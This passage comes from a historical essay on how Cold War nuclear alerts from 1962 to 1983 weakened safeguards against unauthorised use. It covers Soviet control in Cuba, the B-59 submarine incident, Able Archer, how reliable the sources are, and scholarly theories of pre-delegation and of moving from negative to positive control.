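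Historians disagree about whether Pliyev ever had this authority. Norris writes that he did, and that Khrushchev withdrew it after Kennedy's speech on 22 October. Others take the missing signature to mean that he never had it. If Gribkov was right, this was pre-delegation, arranged weeks before the crisis and similar to the authority that some American commanders held at the time.

Moscow's actions once the crisis began are clearer. On the night of 22 October the Presidium, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, considered how to respond to an attack on Cuba. One option was to use the tactical weapons but not yet the strategic ones, according to *Protocol No 60* (Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, 1962). The notes then record an instruction to bring Pliyev's troops to combat readiness, but initially without using atomic weapons. In a telegram that day, Malinovsky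 told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion without Statsenko's missiles or any of Beloborodov's warheads.

On 25 October Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to leave the R-14 warheads aboard the *Aleksandrovsk* and prepare the ship to sail home. Two days later he wrote to Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow (Malinovsky, 1962, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*). The prohibition named missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft.

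The National Security Archive treats this telegram as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow evidently worried that commanders thought they could use the weapons. But the word "confirm" suggests that Malinovsky was repeating an existing ban, perhaps the one from the 22nd, in reply to a message from Pliyev. Either way, by the 27th Pliyev had no permission to use nuclear weapons on his own judgement.

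The physical safeguards weakened at the same time. On the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, Soviet troops unloaded another 44 warheads, all for cruise missiles, from the *Aleksandrovsk*, because Moscow still planned to keep its short-range weapons in Cuba. These warheads needed no codes. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet forces would almost certainly have used tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo against an American landing. That seems too confident, given the ban those forces had just received, although the warheads had no locks to enforce it.

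Moscow tightened its control further in November. At first, on the 9th, it approved a proposal by Khrushchev's envoy in Havana, Anastas Mikoyan, to train Cubans to take over all the remaining Soviet weapons, including the tactical nuclear ones. But then Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, ordered his air defences to fire on low-flying American aircraft, and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan decided that giving Castro the weapons was too risky. On the 22nd he told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade their transfer, though he had most likely made this law up. The last warheads left Cuba on 1 December, and American intelligence had never detected them.

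### The submarine B-59

Malinovsky's ban did not mention torpedoes. Four diesel submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear, and they took their orders from naval headquarters. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that their captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked the submarine and breached its hull.

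Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard one of the submarines, B-59. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov 1997) quotes written instructions that let a captain respond to an armed attack without further orders but mention only conventional weapons. If the captains did have the oral instructions, the navy had loosened control over the torpedoes before the submarines sailed, and the crisis made this much more dangerous.

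The submarines had unreliable contact with Moscow, and their crews learned about the crisis mainly from snatches of American public radio. The temperature was about 50°C in the compartments and over 60°C near the diesel engines, and some sailors fainted. For several days the crews heard American ships setting off explosions to make them surface. The United States had told the Soviet Foreign Ministry on 24 October that its ships would use "four or five harmless explosive sound signals" for this purpose, but the captains later said they never got the message.

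B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October with its batteries exhausted. According to Arkhipov, American aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, dazzled the men there with searchlights and fired their cannon. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was too shocked to give any order, and once he could see again it was clear that the aircraft were firing past the submarine. Arkhipov admitted that Savitsky could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive and then assumed he was under attack. He did not discuss the nuclear torpedo or mention playing any part himself.

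Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another of the submarines, gave a more alarming account in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive. He said that Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

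Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, and two other officers aboard also said that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, but none of the three had been on the conning tower. Ketov had not been on the submarine. Arkhipov had been there, but he was presenting an official version and was angry that the story had come out. Savitsky had died before the others spoke publicly.

A conference in Havana made the incident widely known in October 2002. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". In a 2010 post for Arms Control Wonk, Michael Krepon wrote that three officers voted on whether to fire and that Arkhipov's vote against firing was a veto. But Ketov described no vote, and there would have been little reason to hold one if the order never left the conning tower.

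Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, since several of his colleagues said so and Arkhipov nearly conceded that he might have. The evidence for a formal vote is much weaker. If Ketov was right, the torpedo was not fired because Arkhipov recognised a signal and Savitsky was slow getting down a stairway, neither of which the navy had designed as a safeguard.

### The alerts of October 1969 and October 1973

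In October 1969 President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert. Sagan and Suri explain in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that he wanted to convince Moscow and Hanoi he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. The United States faced no threat of attack, so its forces had no military need to be ready quickly.

SAC had stopped its routine flights with nuclear weapons in 1968, after a B-52 carrying four bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. In late October 1969 it flew armed B-52s again as part of the alert, loosening the limit on flying with live weapons to send a diplomatic signal. The crews still had no authority to use the weapons.

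Nixon authorised the alert but did not fully control how it was carried out. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, officials and officers fought some of his orders, ignored others and often complied only in part. Commanders carried out other orders more vigorously, in ways that suited their organisations. An order to look ready therefore left commanders considerable freedom to decide what to do with the weapons, much as General Taylor's approval of LeMay's proposals had in 1962.

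The alert of October 1973 came near the end of the Arab–Israeli war, after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suggested that he might send troops to the region unilaterally. Late on 24 October, Henry Kissinger and other senior officials put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3, at a meeting that Nixon did not attend. SAC brought B-52s home from Guam, the army readied the 82nd Airborne Division, and the navy sent more ships towards the eastern Mediterranean.

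No safety rule is known to have lapsed during the 1973 alert. It lasted only days and was one level below SAC's alert in 1962, so there was less pressure to improvise. But much less is known about what happened at individual bases in 1973 than in 1962, and the 1962 waivers and rewiring came to light mainly through base and command histories.

### Able Archer and the Soviet response

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. That year they used new message formats and simulated each stage of alert from normal readiness upwards. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

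The Soviet armed forces had already made it quicker to remove nuclear weapons from storage. A directive in October 1983 ordered units to review how long it took to prepare the weapons, move them to the aircraft and hand them to the crews. It allowed 25 minutes to load one weapon and 40 minutes to load two. The 4th Air Army in Poland apparently practised these procedures that month during an inspection by the chief of the General Staff. These details come from a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviewed American intelligence for the White House.

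American intelligence next learned that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert on the evening of 2 November. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the former intelligence chief of U.S. Air Forces in Europe, described the alert in *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989). Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and have it ready within 30 minutes to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If every regiment complied, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

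As Perroots reports it, the order did not say what weapons the aircraft should carry. They were also supposed to carry a pod for jamming enemy radar, but a squadron at Neuruppin asked to leave it off because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron was loading a combination of weapons it had never carried before, and they thought it was a real wartime load.

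The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO Exercise Led to the Soviets Arming 100 Jets* goes further and says the orders were to load nuclear bombs. It notes that one squadron in each regiment typically specialised in nuclear strikes, so an order to arm one squadron per regiment looks more like a nuclear alert. But those squadrons regularly practised loading their weapons, so it is odd that the weight surprised them. The Neuruppin message is therefore weak evidence about nuclear weapons either way.

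Two other sources provide stronger evidence. In December 1983 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported that the alert had also covered the whole 4th Air Army in Poland. Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet Air Forces, had ordered the alert, which "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board added that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. Soviet air units also suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat.

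If these reports are right, Soviet forces took some warheads out of separate storage, on orders from the top of the air force and under procedures they had recently practised. It is less certain that crews loaded them onto aircraft. NATO routinely kept some nuclear-armed fighter-bombers on 15-minute alert, so even a loaded Soviet squadron would have been no readier than those aircraft.

### How serious the alert was

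American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed the idea that Soviet leaders had feared an attack. One argued that Moscow would not have limited the alert to selected air units if it had thought an attack was possible. The advisory board disagreed in 1990, writing that "there is little doubt in our minds that the Soviets were genuinely worried". It noted that Soviet forces had taken many of their measures in secret. That would make sense if they wanted some ability to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared.

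In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, Miles (2021) uses Warsaw Pact sources to argue that there was no real war scare. East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand and reported that it did not reflect how NATO saw the international situation. Several senior Soviet officers later said that nobody had expected a nuclear strike. One explained that the General Staff listened to NATO's nuclear communications every hour and believed it would recognise a real order to fire. Miles also argues that the message about jamming pods does not prove that anyone loaded live nuclear weapons.

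Some Soviet evidence supports the opposing view. In February 1984, a General Staff officer wrote in a confidential journal that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell apart from real preparations for a large attack. The National Security Archive published the passage in 2025, along with copies of the Perroots memorandum, which the State Department had deleted from its official history.

Miles argues persuasively that the Soviet leadership as a whole did not expect war. But he does not discuss the helicopter flights or the report of nuclear preparations in Poland, which matter more for the safeguards. Commanders often arm their forces against an attack they think unlikely. Soviet leaders could have been fairly calm while their air force moved warheads out of storage, and each extra movement would still have added a risk of accident or theft.

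Much of the Soviet system did not change. The CIA told Perroots, in a reply printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), that no other Soviet strategic forces adopted the same posture. American intelligence found no large-scale Warsaw Pact mobilisation, and the alert was over by 11 November. There is no sign that Moscow gave local commanders authority to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was probably the only person who could order their use at a moment's notice, and he was seriously ill. This was a problem for positive control and might have tempted planners to delegate authority, but it did not make an unauthorised launch easier.

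The Americans did not raise their own alert. When Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, about the unusual activity in East Germany, Minter asked whether to increase the real readiness of American aircraft, which he had the authority to do. Perroots advised him to wait because there was too little evidence. He had not yet seen the report about Poland, which arrived in December. He later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known the rest.

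## How reliable the evidence is

Much of the evidence for these cases comes from people who served in the armed forces involved or wrote those forces' histories. Some wrote within months of the events, while others spoke decades later. Their accounts are usually reliable on some claims but not others.

### What each kind of source can show

Unit histories written soon afterwards are best for dates, numbers and movements, because the historians had the message files and could question the officers. They are much weaker on whether anything was dangerous. In their foreword, McMullen and colleagues declined to assess the crisis because they thought it was too soon, "even if an historian's assessment were desirable". They also worked for the command they were describing. Some of their chapters do include lessons, and Air Defense Command's *The Fighter Interceptor Force, 1962-1964* later returned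 to the crisis and its aftermath, but the command was still examining its own conduct.

A technical manual shows what a service told its crews to do, which may differ from what they did. In 1960, inspectors found a squadron at Wurtsmith Air Force Base in Michigan loading nuclear weapons from unauthorised checklists it had written itself. According to Ray, two interceptors at Dover in Delaware stood alert with live Genie nuclear rockets but without the seals that the manual required on their armament switches.

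Safety inspections are better evidence of practice. Ray records that units failed six of about 14 nuclear inspections in late 1960, two of 42 in 1961 and five of 61 in 1962, so standards seem to have improved after 1960. But a pass did not mean that everything was in order. In September 1962, inspectors at Bunker Hill in Indiana found something wrong with every nuclear weapon they examined. The squadron passed its re-inspection on 22 and 23 October, as the alert began, although it may not have finished correcting the faults. Ray's 1962 list also names only home bases, so it is little help in judging practice at the dispersal airfields.

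Interviews decades later can reveal things nobody wrote down, but witnesses often mix what they saw with what they later concluded. In an article from Air Force Global Strike Command, a veteran named Widlar recalled hearing General Power announce DEFCON 2 in plain language "because he wanted the Russians to know". Widlar is a good witness to the announcement, but he could not have observed Power's motive, though he may well be right about it.

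Officials who rebut a claim can often check records that their critics cannot see, so they may well be right about the exact point they deny. But they also choose which point to answer, as the Air Force did in the dispute over the all-zeros code.

### How the record becomes distorted

The first problem is secrecy. According to Burr, the Air Force took more than 13 years to answer a request for SAC's history of the missile crisis and another five to deal with the appeal. The copy it released in 2008 still has cuts. Even an uncut copy would be incomplete, because SAC's historians left out the U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace.

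William Stevens, a former safety official at Sandia, wrote a history of nuclear weapons safety that he wanted specialists across the government to be able to read, but the Department of Energy raised its classification and later released it with cuts, according to the National Security Archive (2022). The Archive also reports that air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961, but their exact number was still secret almost 25 years after the last one was retired. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate an accident rate per weapon.

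People are also reluctant to report their own violations. ADC's commander told his units in 1961 that "Perfection is the only acceptable standard", and a unit that failed an inspection lost its combat-ready status. Both gave crews a reason not to report small mistakes. In 1962 the Air Force added a reporting category called "Dull Sword" for minor faults such as scratches and bent fins, and more reports came in.

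This weakens Ray's claim that mishaps became less common as ADC handled more weapons. He counts eleven mishaps involving nuclear air-to-air weapons or their training versions in 1961 and about fifteen in 1962. If the new category explains the rise, the earlier totals were too low. If the alleged altering of evidence at Malmstrom happened, it would be a much more serious case of concealment.

Researchers also distort the evidence when they collect the most alarming events. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) includes a false warning in Moscow in November 1962. A British intelligence officer received the signal that a Soviet double agent, Oleg Penkovsky, was supposed to give before an attack, and decided not to raise the alarm. A list of such events cannot show how often warnings go wrong, because it omits warnings that people handled without difficulty.

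The wording can also be selective. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a Union of Concerned Scientists fact sheet that argues for taking missiles off high alert, describes a Soviet false alarm of September 1983 in two ways. One passage says that an officer following procedure would have recommended launching missiles, while another says he would have reported an incoming attack, a step much further from war.

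Finally, repetition can make one witness look like several. John Bordne, who served in a missile squadron on Okinawa, says that crews there received an order on 28 October 1962 to launch nuclear cruise missiles, and that the officers on duty held back until a second order cancelled it. According to a 2015 email from Bordne to Perkins, the director of a missile veterans' association, the story spread after he mentioned his memoir in a newspaper article about the crisis and a journalist at the Kyodo news agency took it up. Kyodo's report, which appears in Asia-Pacific Journal's *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, adds one anonymous veteran who confirmed his account.

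*The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, retold Bordne's story with the caveat "if borne out as true". Tovish drew on a three-hour interview with Bordne, a chapter of Bordne's memoir and more than 50 emails between them. Other websites reprinted the article. All this coverage relies on one named witness and one anonymous one. According to emails published by TAC Missileers (2015), a reporter wrote to the association in December 2015 that other veterans of the same squadron had told him Bordne's claims were false.

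The ADC histories have a milder form of this problem. Ray wrote two of the three used here, and one of those two cites the study by McMullen and colleagues. Their agreement that 28 squadrons went to 16 airfields is therefore weaker evidence than three independent counts would be.

### Grading the earlier cases

The grades in the table apply only to the claim in the first column. "Strong" means that detailed records from the time or independent sources support the claim. "Moderate" means good evidence with an important gap, and "weak" means only one indirect account.

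| Claim | Main type of source | Independent confirmation | Remaining dispute | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADC flew Genies below DEFCON 1 | Command histories | Partial: LeMay's memorandum confirms the dispersal | 161 or 169 aircraft | Strong |
| SAC sent B-47s to airfields that did not expect them | ADC divisional histories | Yes: Norris on the dispersal itself | Which safety rules SAC relaxed | Strong |
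| Airmen at Malmstrom rewired a control centre to launch alone | Wing history by Hallsell, using the commander's recollections | Yes: Sagan | Exact date, and who above the wing knew the method | Strong |
| Officers at Malmstrom altered evidence | Newspaper report of a talk by Sagan | None | Whether it happened | Weak |
| A false alarm set interceptors moving on 26 October 1962 | Divisional history | Yes: Sagan | Duluth or Volk Field | Strong |
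| Kennedy let the Air Force load F-100s without coded locks | Later research by Norris | Partial: a censored entry in an Air Force chronology | Whether units loaded them before he agreed | Moderate |
| Minuteman crews needed no outside code before 1977 | Technical manual | Yes: former crew members and a SAC history | Whether eight zeros was the code | Strong |
| Moscow barred General Pliyev from using nuclear weapons on his own judgement | Soviet telegrams | Yes: notes of a Presidium meeting | Whether he had this authority earlier | Strong |
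| The captain of B-59 called for the nuclear torpedo | Interviews decades later | Partial: several officers, but none who said so was on the conning tower | Whether officers voted | Moderate |
| Soviet units took warheads out of storage in November 1983 | American intelligence reports | Unclear: the reports may share a source | Whether crews loaded live weapons | Moderate |

Most of the evidence graded strong is about what people did with aircraft and equipment. The evidence about who knew of a change and whether they approved it is usually weaker.

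### What 517 flights can prove

ADC's interceptors made 517 flights with nuclear weapons during the crisis, and Ray reports no serious accident. When a drug trial similarly finds no cases of a feared side effect, medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Suppose that every flight has the same chance, p, of a serious accident, and that one flight does not affect another. The chance of no accident in n flights is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

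(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 517 flights, this is 3/517, or about 0.6% per flight. The table shows how likely a clean record would be at several levels of risk.

| True risk per flight | Chance of no accident in 517 flights | Accidents expected in 517 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 172 | 5% | 3 |

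The record is therefore compatible with a very safe operation, but also with a risk of one in 1,000 per flight, which few people would find acceptable for nuclear weapons. At that rate, ADC could have expected one serious accident for every two alerts of this size. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below one in a million, ADC would have needed about three million flights without an accident.

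The 161 aircraft in the first wave flew with fewer precautions than the later flights, and the upper limit for those aircraft alone is 3/161, or about 1.9%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a result of zero. A destroyed interceptor would have been hard to hide, but whether an accident was "serious" is partly a matter of judgement. Ray's own list of mishaps includes two GAR-11 missiles that crews dented at the Grand Island dispersal base in November 1962. If the F-106 that ran off the runway at Hulman Field counts as serious, the upper limit on the rate of serious accidents for all 517 flights rises to about 0.9%.

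The rate of lesser mishaps is even harder to estimate because ADC, despite its reporting procedures, depended on units to admit their mistakes. Drug safety has a similar problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using spontaneous reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

### What near misses mean

Readers disagree about whether these incidents show that nuclear weapons are very dangerous or that the safeguards work. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Pelopidas draws on declassified documents, testimony and interviews and concludes that the world has been lucky. The Union of Concerned Scientists concedes that only one or two things went wrong in most incidents, but argues that failures are frequent and that each one leaves fewer safeguards in place, so sooner or later too many could fail at once.

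*“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that none came very close to disaster. It gives much of the credit to the people in charge, who were nearly always careful. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 despite many crises and wars.

The risk of an accidental explosion depends heavily on whether several safeguards could fail together. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two 4-megaton bombs. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed. A defender of layered safeguards could respond that the sixth, a switch in the "safe" position, prevented an explosion.

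Sandia's reports on the accident, which the government released in fuller form in 2021, explain why so many devices failed. As the aircraft broke up, it pulled out the cords that connected the bomb to the cockpit. The bomb then went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell, according to the National Security Archive. The five devices failed together because the crash resembled a deliberate drop, so they offered much less protection than five independent barriers would have.

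A near miss is more reassuring if the barrier that held would probably hold again. The switch at Goldsboro was a deliberate safeguard, but in September 1983 the barrier was a Soviet officer's belief that the United States would not attack with only five missiles. Another officer might have reported the attack as real. Tertrais can fairly count careful people as part of the system, but twelve technical incidents are a small sample. Even if all twelve were equally dangerous and people or devices stopped every one, the chance of failing to stop the next could still be as high as about 22% (the 95% upper limit). His argument therefore has to depend on the details of each incident, which are often secret.

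Tertrais is right that lists of close calls can exaggerate the danger, and the Okinawa story may be an example. But the evidence seems to favor the more worried view of alerts. An alert can weaken several safeguards at once and for the same reason, as it did for the first interceptors to disperse in October 1962.

### Documents that would settle particular disputes

Some of the disputes could end with a single document, if it survives:

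- **Malmstrom:** A dated copy of the Ballistic Systems Division's evaluation would show whether engineers tested the control centre before or after the rewiring. To prove the alleged cover-up, a researcher would need the investigators' file or two conflicting versions of the same record.
- **The alarm of 26 October:** Control tower or command post logs from Duluth and Volk Field should show where the interceptors moved.
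- **F-100s in Europe:** The uncensored entry for 27 October in the Air Force's European chronology would show what the Joint Chiefs authorised. The chronology, available from the National Security Archive, also cites a Top Secret message of 6 December 1962 on the command's weaknesses and strengths in the crisis, which might reveal whether units had loaded the bombs early.
- **The Minuteman code:** A wiring diagram of the 1973 launch panel, or SAC's instructions for setting it, would show whether the zeros unlocked anything.
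- **ADC's waivers:** Ray's footnotes identify messages by number and date, including one that ADC sent to Air Force headquarters on 14 December 1962. Researchers could request these individually to see what ADC told its superiors about the rules it had relaxed.
- **The Soviet alert of 1983:** Records from the weapons storage sites in Poland and East Germany would show which warheads left and when they came back. Loading records from the air regiments could then show whether crews put them on aircraft.

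## Cold War explanations of why alerts weaken restraint

Several American scholars have argued that an alert moves a nuclear force from negative control, which prevents unauthorised use, towards positive control, which ensures that forces carry out valid orders. They disagree about why this happens, and the cases from 1962 to 1983 fit some of their explanations better than others.

### From negative to positive control

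A large nuclear force has many scattered weapons but only a few headquarters and radio links to control them. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that 1% to 5% of either superpower's weapons could disable the other's command system, and thought 1% was probably enough. A force that kept its peacetime rules late into a crisis could therefore lose a war to a fairly small attack, because nobody could release its weapons even though most were intact. To avoid this, armed forces prepare to make release easier as a crisis gets worse.

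Part of the loosening during an alert follows written procedures. Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, thought the rest was unavoidably spontaneous, because too many commanders would be responding to their own circumstances for anyone to direct them all. In October 1962, for example, the US Navy hunted Soviet submarines under its own rules of engagement, and the committee advising Kennedy did not know in advance. Steinbruner conceded that such episodes did no serious harm, and that forces had changed too much since 1962 for the missile crisis to be a good guide. The superpowers never put their forces of the 1980s on full alert against each other, so the most alarming part of the argument is untested.

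Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, put more weight on fear of losing command. *Mad Fiction* (Blair 2014), his review of Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, describes secret American studies that all found that a few Soviet weapons could decapitate the US command. Planners who doubted they could retaliate after such an attack looked for ways to fire sooner. They could launch on warning, let generals fire without the President, or strike first. In Blair's view, safeguards were already inadequate in peacetime and "degenerated in a crisis".

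Blair describes coded locks that protected SAC's bombs in storage. When crews loaded the bombs onto alert bombers, they opened these locks by setting them to zero and relied instead on a coded switch in the cockpit, which controlled the bomb bay. The switch restrained the bomber's own crew, but presumably not a thief who took a bomb off the aircraft.

Paul Bracken of Yale University, who wrote *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), stressed that the two sides' alerts can reinforce each other, because each side detects the other's preparations and responds with more of its own. Steps that look prudent separately can therefore lead to an outcome neither side planned. His *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (2019) lists "the delegated flow of launch authority" among the processes at work across the world's nuclear forces.

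Scott Sagan's explanation in *The Limits of Safety* depends less on fear. It draws on two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology. One holds that good design and management can prevent serious accidents, and the other that such accidents are rare but inevitable. According to a review of the book, Sagan tests both against cases that include the missile crisis and the B-52 crash at Thule. On this account, commanders loosen safeguards partly because their organisations reward readiness, and old routines continue in conditions that make them dangerous, as the test launch at Vandenberg did.

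Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, adds a conflict over who should decide. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) describes a third demand besides "always" and "never", that civilians control nuclear weapons much more tightly than other arms. Officers may want to fire weapons before an enemy destroys them, while civilians may prefer losing some forces to widening the war. The two groups may also understand the same instructions differently and not find out until a crisis.

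All of these causes could operate in one alert, but each would leave different evidence. If the loosening is mostly planned, it should appear in documents from before the crisis and end with the alert. If fear of losing command is the main cause, the loosening should mostly affect the arrangements for releasing weapons. If habit matters more, commanders should loosen rules even when an attack is unlikely, and these should often be rules they already disliked. If civil-military distrust is a cause, officers should work around limits that civilians had set.

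### Pre-delegation

Pre-delegation is the clearest planned form of the shift. Eisenhower approved it for air defence in late 1956 and for other emergencies in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The table is based on a later account by the Archive, which draws partly on a summary that national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote for President Johnson in 1964.

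| Situation | What senior commanders could do on their own |
|---|---|
| Bombers approaching the United States, or submarines about to fire missiles at it | Attack them with nuclear weapons without consulting the President |
| Attack on American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not automatically against Soviet territory, after making "every effort" to consult the President |
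| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | If SAC's commander could not reach the President, order an attack on Soviet territory |

Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording of his instructions to commanders. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, reports that Eisenhower thought delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and their authority lasted only until they could reach the President or a successor. But the instructions did not clearly separate conventional from nuclear attacks on forces overseas, so the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if a conventional invasion had overwhelmed his troops.

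The case for pre-delegation is that the alternatives were worse. Feaver and Geers point out that a nuclear attack might kill most of the President's legal successors, and few of the survivors would be ready to run a nuclear war. Communications that could survive any attack would have been prohibitively expensive, even if engineers could have built them. Pre-delegation cost almost nothing and kept a legal chain of command. Its weakness is that a commander with the means to order a launch alone can also make an unauthorised launch look authorised to subordinates, so the remaining safeguard is the commander's own integrity.

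There was some reason to worry about how commanders understood their authority. In 1957 General LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. None of the situations Eisenhower approved included bombers still on the ground.

Kennedy signed no new letters of instruction but left the ones he inherited in force, even though Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Blair explains this as deference. Kennedy's advisers wanted to end the practice, but he worried that overruling a revered general like Eisenhower would hurt his standing at the Pentagon. General Power, who still commanded SAC when it went to DEFCON 2, had no doubt that he could order a strike if he lost contact with Kennedy.

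The alert did not activate this authority, which required an attack, but it made a mistake more likely. More loaded bombers were at risk of crashing, and Blair writes that communication problems plagued SAC's forces during the crisis. In January 1963 McNamara told other officials that a commander might confuse an accidental explosion with an all-out attack, and that only the President should decide how to respond. Even so, in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

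The instructions contained a more serious danger. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports that until October 1968 they provided for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack. The strike was to follow even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. A presidential review four years earlier had left this provision in place. Johnson then changed the orders to allow a limited response against the country responsible, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. His adviser Walt Rostow told him of the earlier instructions, "This was dangerous," and the Joint Chiefs agreed.

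It is unclear when pre-delegation ended, or whether it has. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the government planned to revoke at least some of it in 1976, while Blair's studies indicate that it continued at least through the late 1980s.

Soviet leaders shared the fear of losing command, but according to Blair they avoided pre-delegation and instead dug deep bunkers and built a "dead hand" system that automated retaliation. In *False alarms and incidents*, Podvig (2025) writes that the Soviet Union did not keep nuclear-armed bombers on alert, and that its early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads. If General Gribkov was right about the oral instructions to commanders in Cuba, Soviet leaders made at least one exception to the ban on delegation. Still, the contrast suggests that delegation depends on how much a government trusts its generals as well as how much it fears decapitation.

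### A rule for when to loosen

A simple inequality shows when loosening a safeguard makes sense:

q × d × V > u × C

The left side is the expected benefit of loosening the safeguard, where q is the chance of an attack during the alert, d is the chance that the safeguard would block a valid response, and V is the loss if it does. The right side is the expected harm, where u is the added chance of unauthorised or accidental use during the same period and C is the harm from such use.

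Suppose that V equals C, so that only the probabilities matter, and that d is 0.2.

| Chance of attack (q) | Added chance of unwanted use (u) | Benefit divided by harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.2 | Keep the safeguard |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 200 | Loosen it |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 2 | Loosen it, narrowly |

The first two rows show why a sensible peacetime rule can look absurd in a crisis. The safeguard is the same, but an attack is a thousand times more likely. In the third row, the crisis also makes errors more likely, and the ratio falls from 200 to 2. A modest mistake in estimating the chance of attack is then enough to reverse the answer. If the true chance is 0.004 instead of 0.01, the ratio is 0.8 and the safeguard should stay.

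There are good reasons to expect u to rise. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* lists eleven dangerous events connected with the missile crisis, some of which resulted from changes meant to improve readiness. False alarms also become more dangerous in a crisis. Barrett quotes Blair's finding that NORAD gave roughly equal weight to satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two could justify high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence might already be positive, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough. The American official Paul Nitze warned that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during a crisis.

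Assuming that V equals C also favours loosening. Retaliation does not undo an attack, so the loss from blocking it is mainly whatever it would have prevented, plus any deterrence lost beforehand if the enemy knew about the weakness. An unauthorised strike could start a war that would not otherwise have happened. If V is only a tenth of C, the ratio in the third row falls from 2 to 0.2.

For defensive weapons, by contrast, V can be far larger than C. An interceptor that cannot fire its Genie might let a bomber reach a city, while a crash would most likely contaminate an airfield. Flying the rockets to safer bases could then be worthwhile even if an attack was unlikely. Feaver and Geers likewise find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons, which have little time to work and would mostly explode over North America.

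Loosening can also raise q, the chance of attack. If the other side sees preparations for war and fears for its own command system, it has more reason to strike first. Bracken's and Steinbruner's arguments imply that q depends partly on what one's own forces do, whereas the rule treats it as a fact about the enemy.

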